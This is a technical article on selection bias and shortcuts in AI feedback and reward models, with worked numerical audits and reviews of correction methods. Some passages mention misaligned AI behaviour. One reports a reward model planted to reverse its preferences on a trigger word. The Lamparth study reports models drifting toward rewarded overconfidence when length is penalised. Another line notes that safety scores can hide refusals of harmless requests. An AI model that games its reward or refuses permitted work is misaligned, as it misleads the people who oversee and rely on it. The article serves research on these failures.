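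The search also found patterns in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its safety questions, for example, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred answer. This part of the study didn't test any reward model so, like a record-only baseline, it shows only that a shortcut exists. The search can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, such as length or list markers, so it would miss an author's tone.

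Another approach examines the model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers edited pairs of answers, without changing their content, until a reward model preferred the worse one. In one kind of edit, GPT-4o rephrased the words that most affected the score. In another, they added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one.

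For each feature j, they measured the gap between the two answers,

d_j = |z_j(better answer) − z_j(worse answer)|,

where z_j is the feature's average activity over an answer. They call a feature unstable if the edits change its average gap by more than a chosen amount. A small classifier given all the gaps could tell reworded pairs from original ones with 94.6% accuracy for one reward model. With the model's raw internal activity instead, the accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

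The classifier detects a change in the edited pairs, but not necessarily the change that reversed the preference. GPT-4o had rewritten every edited pair and none of the originals, so the features may partly reflect GPT-4o's wording. Adding pairs that GPT-4o rewrote without reversing the preference would help separate the effect of its wording from that of the reversal.

The researchers also suppressed the features that the edits had activated most, which tests their influence more directly. For the same reward model, this restored the right preference in only 29.5% of reworded pairs. The figure was 95.1% for a different reward model, which its developers had trained to reverse its preferences whenever a trigger word appeared. Internal features can therefore explain a simple, planted shortcut quite well, but they explained much less of the response to ordinary rewording. An analyst looking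 for reliance on the recording process would first need pairs of records that differ only in how they were recorded.

### A worked audit of incident reports

Suppose a company runs AI agents for its customers, and staff write a report whenever an agent causes harm. A model trained on 6,000 past reports gives each new one a severity score from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more triggers an urgent review. Staff tend to write more about serious incidents, so the company wants to know whether the model uses a report's length to score it. The numbers here are invented.

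The company first trains a baseline to predict the old severity labels from each report's word count, author, team and time of day. This takes almost no effort, but it can only show whether the labels correlate with these features.

The main test needs new reports. The company ranks past incidents by harm recorded in its system logs, such as the number of customers affected, and draws 50 at random from each quarter of the ranking. It doesn't use the old labels for this, because long reports may have influenced them. Working from the logs, staff write four versions of each of the 200 incidents:

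- **Short:** about 100 words, containing every fact on a checklist.
- **Padded:** about 300 words, containing the same facts.
- **Detailed:** about 300 words, with further relevant facts from the logs.
- **Altered:** the short version with one important fact changed, such as 10,000 customers affected instead of 10.

Writers are assigned to versions at random, so that no writer's style is tied to one kind of report. Other staff, who don't know the model's scores, check that the short and padded versions contain the same facts.

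Suppose the average scores are 50 for the short reports, 58 for the padded ones, 61 for the detailed ones and 65 for the altered ones. Padding adds 8 points without adding any facts. The detailed reports score 11 points higher than the short ones, but only 3 of those points come from the extra facts. The altered reports score 15 points higher than the short ones, so the content does affect the model's scores.

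The company should decide in advance how large a difference matters, say 3 points. If the differences between padded and short versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for 200 incidents is 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of padding is then about 5 to 11 points, which is clearly above the 3-point threshold. If the measured effect were zero, the interval would run from about −3 to 3 points, which would rule out a much larger average effect.

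| Record-only baseline | Effect of padding | Effect of the altered fact | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Near zero | Large | Length or another trace predicts the labels, but the model doesn't rely on length in these reports |
| Strong | Large | Large | The model uses both length and content |
| Strong | Large | Near zero | The model may be reading little except length, so the company should stop using it until it has tested other facts |
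| Weak | Large | Large | The model uses length, perhaps only for some subjects, or learned to do so before this training |
| Any | Near zero | Near zero | The model may depend on something else, such as the author or set phrases, and the company should search for other patterns |

Staff should also rate the short and padded versions, with each person seeing only one version of an incident. If their ratings rise by about 8 points too, the model has probably learned a human habit, and the training labels contain the same error. If the ratings don't change, the model probably learned the association because longer reports in the archive usually described worse incidents.

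Existing reports provide a further check. Suppose one team's form limits reports to 150 words. If the model relies on length, it should score this team's incidents lower than other teams' incidents with similar harm in the logs. A gap would support the result from the padded reports, but it would be weak evidence alone, because the team may handle different kinds of incident. None of these comparisons covers unreported incidents, and the archive can't show how the model would score them.

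An average of 8 points doesn't show how many decisions would change. Suppose the model sends 40 of the 200 incidents to urgent review in both versions, 20 only when padded and 4 only when short. The decision then depends on the write-up for 24 incidents, or 12%. The company should look first at the incidents that qualify only when padded and are serious according to the logs, because a busy employee's short report could keep them from an urgent review.

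## Collecting and correcting oversight data

In the running example, the log alone allows any share of good answers from 16% to 96%. Auditing 100 random silent cases narrowed this range to about 65% to 79%. Grading only 50 would still help a lot. If graders found 35 good answers in a random 50 of the 800 silent cases, the estimate for all 1,000 cases would again be 72%.

A share of 70% in a sample of 50 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The unrated answers make up four fifths of the total, so the standard error for all 1,000 is 5.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 82%. Grading 50 answers cuts the range from 80 points to 20, and grading another 150 would halve it.

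The audit also shows that users reacted more often to good answers than to bad ones. They reacted to 160 of an estimated 720 good answers (22%) and 40 of an estimated 280 bad ones (14%). These rates can't be calculated from the log alone, and an operator can use them to correct later ratings as long as users' habits stay the same.

### Designing the collection

An audit is unbiased only if the operator selects cases without regard to what the answers contain. The simplest way is to pick them at random before anyone reads them. Graders shouldn't know whether the user reacted, because a thumbs-down could sway them. The sample should also include some answers that users rated. If graders reject 10 of 50 answers that got a thumbs-up, the operator learns that the recorded label Y often differs from the true quality Y*. Grading only unrated answers would miss this.

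A sample large enough to estimate an average may be too small to find rare failures. If none of 50 randomly chosen answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 48 of the 800. To find rare harm, an operator can grade a larger share of the answers that an automatic check flags. If the operator also records each answer's chance of selection, weighting can correct the estimates for the uneven sampling.

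Scheduled measurement applies the same idea over time. A hospital can test a random group of patients at fixed hours, whether or not anyone is worried about them, and a chatbot can request a rating after a randomly chosen turn. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) reports that thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations. Ratings at random turns would show how much of this clustering comes from when users choose to rate.

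People can ignore a request, so the operator should log every request as well as every rating. The propensity then splits into two parts:

P(rating) = P(asked) × P(answers | asked).

The operator knows exactly how likely each user was to be asked, because it sets that probability. Suppose the system asks 100 randomly chosen users and 60 reply. A log of requests lets the operator distinguish the 40 who didn't reply from the users who were never asked, so it needs an assumption only about those 40.

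For paid raters, the most useful step is to assign prompts at random, so that raters' aims don't influence which prompts they judge. But a layperson may then be given a question about drug interactions, so a company could assign most prompts by expertise and a small share at random. The company could also randomise the order of the two answers and the time allowed, to measure how much these conditions change raters' choices.

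### Weighting by the propensity

When the chance of recording varies in a known way, inverse-propensity weighting corrects for it. Let π be a case's propensity. The method gives each recorded case a weight of 1/π, so a case with a one-in-ten chance of a label stands for ten cases. The estimated average over N cases is

(1/N) × Σ R × Y* / π.

R is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its average is π. Each term therefore averages to π × Y* / π, which is Y*, and the whole sum averages to the true mean. This requires positivity, meaning π is never zero, because each term divides by π.

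In the earlier example of code and poems, graders labelled half of the 500 code answers and found 200 good ones. They labelled a tenth of the 500 poems and found 20 good ones. Counting each code label twice and each poem label ten times gives an estimate of 400 + 200 = 600 good answers out of 1,000, or 60%, which is the true figure. The raw average of the labels was 73%.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method from survey statistics and causal inference to recommender systems. In one experiment, they filled in a complete table of ratings by 944 people for 1,683 films, then revealed only 5% of it, mostly high ratings. They used the revealed ratings to evaluate artificial sets of predictions. One set predicted five stars for many of the table's one-star ratings, and another did the same for an equal number of its four-star ratings.

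| Predictions | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted test ranked the worse predictions first because it rarely included the one-star films that those predictions got wrong. Weighting corrected the ranking, but here the researchers knew the propensities exactly because they had set them.

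#### Low propensities

Weighting becomes unreliable when some propensities are very low. A case with Y* = 1 and propensity π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated total, which is 1 for a propensity of 50%, 9 for 10%, and 99 for 1%. In the example, the estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points if graders select answers independently, and the 200 good poems account for about four fifths of the variance. If graders labelled only 1% of the poems, the standard error would be 14 points, and one extra good poem in the sample would raise the estimate by 10 points.

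Thumb ratings are in this range. Nam and colleagues found them on 0.6% of turns, so one click stands for about 167 turns. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which often reduces the variance but introduces a small bias. Schnabel and colleagues also show that deliberately overstating very small propensities can help, because the gain in stability may outweigh the added bias.

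#### Recording that depends on the unseen value

If the estimated propensity π̂ is wrong, each case counts π/π̂ times as much as it should. Suppose the operator in the running example knows only that 20% of answers draw a reaction and gives every rating a weight of 5. The weighted total is 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, so the estimated share of good answers is still the uncorrected 80%. Good answers count 1.11 times each and bad ones 0.71 times, because the real propensities are about 22% and 14%. Adding topic, length and hour to the model of π doesn't help if users still react at different rates to good and bad answers that match on all three.

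Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities in two ways. One uses Bayes' rule:

π(y) = s × q(y) / t(y).

Here π(y) is the chance that a user rates a product whose true rating would be y, such as five stars. The share of all cases that have ratings is s, the share of volunteered ratings equal to y is q(y), and the share of all cases whose true rating is y is t(y). The volunteered ratings are enough to calculate s and q(y), but t(y) requires a random sample. A logistic regression can instead predict which cases have ratings from facts such as the user's age and the type of product. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that, among cases where those facts are the same, the true rating doesn't affect whether the user rates.

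The researchers used Bayes' rule on the Yahoo song ratings, estimating the denominator from 5% of the random ratings. Mean squared error on the other random ratings fell from 1.89 to 0.99. They used the regression in a simulated coat shop, where 290 people each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. There, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The songs and coats differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the random sample, but the theory also predicts a larger benefit when one is available.

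### The doubly robust form

A second safeguard is a model m(X) that predicts the quality of every case from its content. The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors on recorded cases:

(1/N) × Σ [ m(X) + R × (Y* − m(X)) / π̂ ].

If labels are missing at random, the average error for cases with content X is

(m(X) − true mean) × (1 − π/π̂).

This product is zero if either factor is zero, so the estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensities are.

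Suppose m predicts that 70% of the code answers and 70% of the poems are good, for a total of 700 good answers. Among the 250 labelled code answers, 200 are good where m predicted 175, and the surplus of 25 counts double. Among the 50 labelled poems, 20 are good where m predicted 35, and the shortfall of 15 counts ten times. The corrected total is 700 + 50 − 150 = 600, which is right even though the predictions were wrong, because the weights were right. If m had correctly predicted 80% and 40%, the errors would add up to zero within each topic, and the estimate would be right whatever weights the two topics had. If m predicts 70% for both and every label has the same weight, the predictions and the weights are both wrong, and the estimate returns to 73%.

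The estimate gives no protection against bias when, among cases with the same kind of content, the chance of being recorded depends on Y*. The errors on recorded cases are then unrepresentative, so the predictions fitted to those cases and the propensities based on content both fail.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts the form to pairwise comparisons. The method estimates how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of the model that wrote the training pairs. A preference model replaces m, and the ratio between the two models' probabilities of writing an answer replaces 1/π̂. The estimate converges on the truth if either the preference model or the estimated probabilities for the model that wrote the training pairs are correct. The weights adjust for which answers appeared in the data, but every pair in this setting has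 a human judgment, so the method doesn't address raters who decline to vote.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Many developers now have an AI judge label most comparisons and people label a few. Simply pooling the two sets leaves the judge's errors in place, because its labels far outnumber the human ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human-labelled pairs to measure the judge's error and subtract it:

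corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − average over human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label).

This has much the same structure as the doubly robust estimate, with the AI judge in the role of m.

For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers it 68% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 70% gives a corrected figure of 60%. The AI labels add little precision unless the judge and people agree closely on individual pairs. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected figure's standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 12%, it falls to about 1.6.

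The weight w handles pairs that came from different models. It is the product of two ratios, one for each answer. If both answers are three times as likely in the AI-labelled set, the pair counts nine times. These weights can grow large quickly, as inverse propensities do.

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to direct preference optimisation and also give a version that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the corrected methods came close to the performance of training entirely on human labels. But the correction treats human labels as the truth. If people and the judge overrate lists equally, the gap between them is zero and the correction subtracts nothing.

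### Learning from copies and clicks

An operator without ratings may still have a log of which answers users copied, but such a log contains no definite dislikes. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM, presented at ICML in 2026, for these logs. It sorts every answer into one of four hidden groups.

| Group | User likes the answer | User acts | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
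| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Blank |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Blank |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Blank |

One small network estimates p, the chance that the user likes an answer, and another estimates a, the chance that the user acts. A copy counts fully as a like. A blank counts partly as a like, with weight

w = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa),

and as a dislike with weight 1 − w. If p is 0.5 and a is 0.4, each blank counts as 0.375 of a like. The training loss for p is

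−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)],

with w = 1 for copies. A matching loss trains a. The program recalculates the weights after every update, much like the standard statistical procedure called expectation maximisation.

By the unbiasedness theorem, if the group probabilities are correct, this loss equals, on average, the loss that complete labels would give. The proof averages P(liked | record, content) over the possible records, which gives P(liked | content). But the correct group probabilities depend on p, which the method has to learn. The theorem shows that the right answer is consistent with the method, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that answer.

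The log determines only the product p × a, so the updates can't determine p and a separately. Suppose 20% of users copy a certain kind of answer. Starting from p = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a blank counts as 0.375 of a like, and the next estimate of p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Starting from p = 0.8 and a = 0.25, a blank counts as 0.75 of a like, and the next estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Training can stop at either pair. Swapping p and a also leaves the fit unchanged, and the two networks can't be told apart by their design or input, which are the same. Something other than the fit, such as the starting values or the limits of small networks, has to determine which solution training reaches.

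#### Results on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with complete labels, from which they simulated copies. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Blanks treated as dislikes | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
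| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating blanks as dislikes, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. The researchers then trained two language models on the PKU-SafeRLHF rewards. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, one of them gave safe responses 84% of the time when trained with the naive reward model and 93% of the time with ImplicitRM. The safety scores count refusals as safe, so they don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

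The simulation fits the method's assumptions poorly. The factorisation requires liking and acting to be independent once the content is known. In the simulation, users always act on answers they like and act on half of those they dislike. Independence would still hold if the text completely determined whether an answer was liked, but the networks receive only a numerical summary of the text, and their predictions from it are far from perfect.

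This mismatch probably does little harm, because a disliked answer never produces a copy whether or not the user acts, so only the chance of acting on a liked answer affects the log. A more serious problem is that this chance hardly varies in the simulation. It starts at 100%, and the researchers then hide copies at random to make them rarer. The simulation therefore doesn't seem to include their motivating case, in which users copy facts but seldom copy conversation they enjoyed.

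When Wang and colleagues froze the network that estimates a, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the chance of acting varies between answers. But a frozen network probably also gets the average chance wrong, which would hurt predictions even if the true chance were constant. A stronger test would use data on real copying and ask a random sample of the same users whether they liked the answer.

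#### Noise and selection together

In March 2026, *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, proposed a related method to correct two faults in clicks, copies and upvotes. Some recorded reactions are mistakes, and users are more likely to react to answers they feel strongly about. The method's loss function models the mistakes, and the method reweights the reactions using propensities, which are estimates of how likely a user is to react to an answer.

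The usual way to correct for mistaken ratings requires knowing how often users make them. Suppose 5% of users who dislike an answer click thumbs-up by accident, and 5% of those who like it click thumbs-down. If 80% of clicks are thumbs-up, the share of users who liked their answer is (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 83%. If both error rates were 10%, the same clicks would imply 87.5%. An operator could estimate the error rates by asking a sample of users to confirm their clicks.

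The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. The reweighting has the problem described above for inverse-propensity weights. If strong feelings drive reactions, the chance that someone reacts depends on their unseen opinion, and weights based on the content remove the bias only if the content captures those feelings. The gains show that the method is useful on these benchmarks, but they can't confirm that the content captures those feelings in a live product.

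### What clinical methods offer

Medical statisticians have three main ways to build the recording process into a model.

| Method | Treatment of missing values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missingness indicators | Adds a column showing whether each value exists | Predictions can go wrong when staff change what they record |
| Pattern-specific models | Fits a separate model to each combination of recorded inputs | Ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations, many with few patients |
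| Joint models | Gives recording and illness linked equations | The size of the correction depends on the assumed link |

Indicators and pattern-specific models suit prediction under a stable policy. Neither requires accurate estimates of the missing values, and pattern-specific models don't fill them in. Joint models suit questions about the illness itself, such as how blood sugar varies with income.

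ImplicitRM is closest to a joint model, but it has less informative data. The joint model of Yang and colleagues used repeated visits and test results, so it could compare the glucose levels of patients who came often with those of patients who came rarely. A log of copied answers doesn't record dislikes, and users often have only one chance to react to each answer.

Developers of reward models could also use the indicator. They could give the model an input that labels each training comparison as volunteered, requested or audited, then set the label to "audited" whenever they use the model. This would work only if the audited comparisons covered enough kinds of content for the model to learn how the three sources differ.

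### Training out a known shortcut

All these corrections change how much each label counts. Another approach adds comparisons designed to break the link between a shortcut and the label.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time, and the better version becomes the preferred answer. A second set of pairs attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. The loss for a tie with score gap Δ is

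−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The developer does not need to identify the shortcut.

Machine rewriting can leave traces, as it did in POVID, where the edited answer was always labelled as worse. Crome labels a rewritten answer as better when the edit improved it and worse when the edit damaged it, so recognising the rewriting isn't enough to predict the label. A model could still identify damaged answers if they have a distinctive style.

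With one base model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% for ordinary training to 87.8%, with most of the gain in safety and reasoning. An earlier method, RRM, which also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. On reWordBench, which rewords or decorates the test items without changing their meaning, Crome did better than ordinary training and RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was 20% lower than on the original items, compared with a drop of 22% for RRM, which means that much of the sensitivity to wording remained.

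One possible reason is that a tie on an unrelated question teaches the model to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant, and the model could still reward style in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties on the original question, rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one. That version did best on reWordBench, while the unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

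#### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why ties can correct a shortcut, such as favouring longer answers, when more ordinary data does not. A model learns to favour length if preferred answers are longer on average, or if length correlates with real quality. Both patterns come from how the comparisons were produced, so more comparisons from the same source preserve them. In a tie, the two answers are equal in quality and differ only in the shortcut feature, and each is the winner half the time.

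Training on a tie changes the model only if the model currently scores the two answers differently. In the paper's simplified model, the strength of the change is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the score gap. A gap of 2 points has about 7.6 times the effect of a gap of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore first train on the original data, then score a pool of possible ties and keep those with the largest gaps.

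They tested this on a small Llama model with two artificial tasks. In one, the model chose between hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% for ties with the largest gaps and 74.6% for randomly chosen ones. In the other task, safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%, so even the ties with the largest gaps left many errors.

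The researchers knew the shortcut in both tasks and could build nearly exact ties. Ties are harder to build in ordinary text, because padding an answer can also make it clearer or duller. The short and padded incident reports in the worked audit would make good ties, since staff checked that they contained the same facts. The company would need to keep some of these pairs out of training so it could test the corrected model on them.

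### When one bias replaces another

Removing a shortcut from the reward doesn't guarantee a better language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments). They did four training runs at each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
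|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate of sycophantic reversals showed no reliable change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

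Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which the reward model also rewarded. The length penalty alone could account for some of the result, because hedges and explanations take up space and a model that has to be brief may drop them regardless of the reward model. Training with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate the two effects. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have counted the correction as a success.

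The paper also proves that ordinary tests of reward models can fail to detect this problem. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting language models. After training, one language model improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, one gets no better and picks up a new bias, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. Every score calculated on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. This can happen because training moves the language model towards answers that the test set may barely contain.

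A correction for length can appear to work on average while leaving reward models biased. When Lamparth and colleagues applied an existing correction to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the length bias was stronger than before the correction.

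The researchers reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve reported better results after training or selection with the corrected reward, but didn't track enough other features to show whether the bias had moved. Some of Crome's tests are of this stronger kind, because Srivastava and colleagues also used its scores to choose among many answers and measured the correctness and safety of the chosen ones. Those results don't show whether the chosen answers also became more confident or flattering.

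Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different language models on the corrected reward, or using it to select their answers, and then measuring the answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. This can detect shifts only in features that someone measures. It also requires new quality labels, because the old audit sample contains answers from the old model. An operator who retrains the assistant in the running example would have to draw another 50 answers from the new version and have people grade them.
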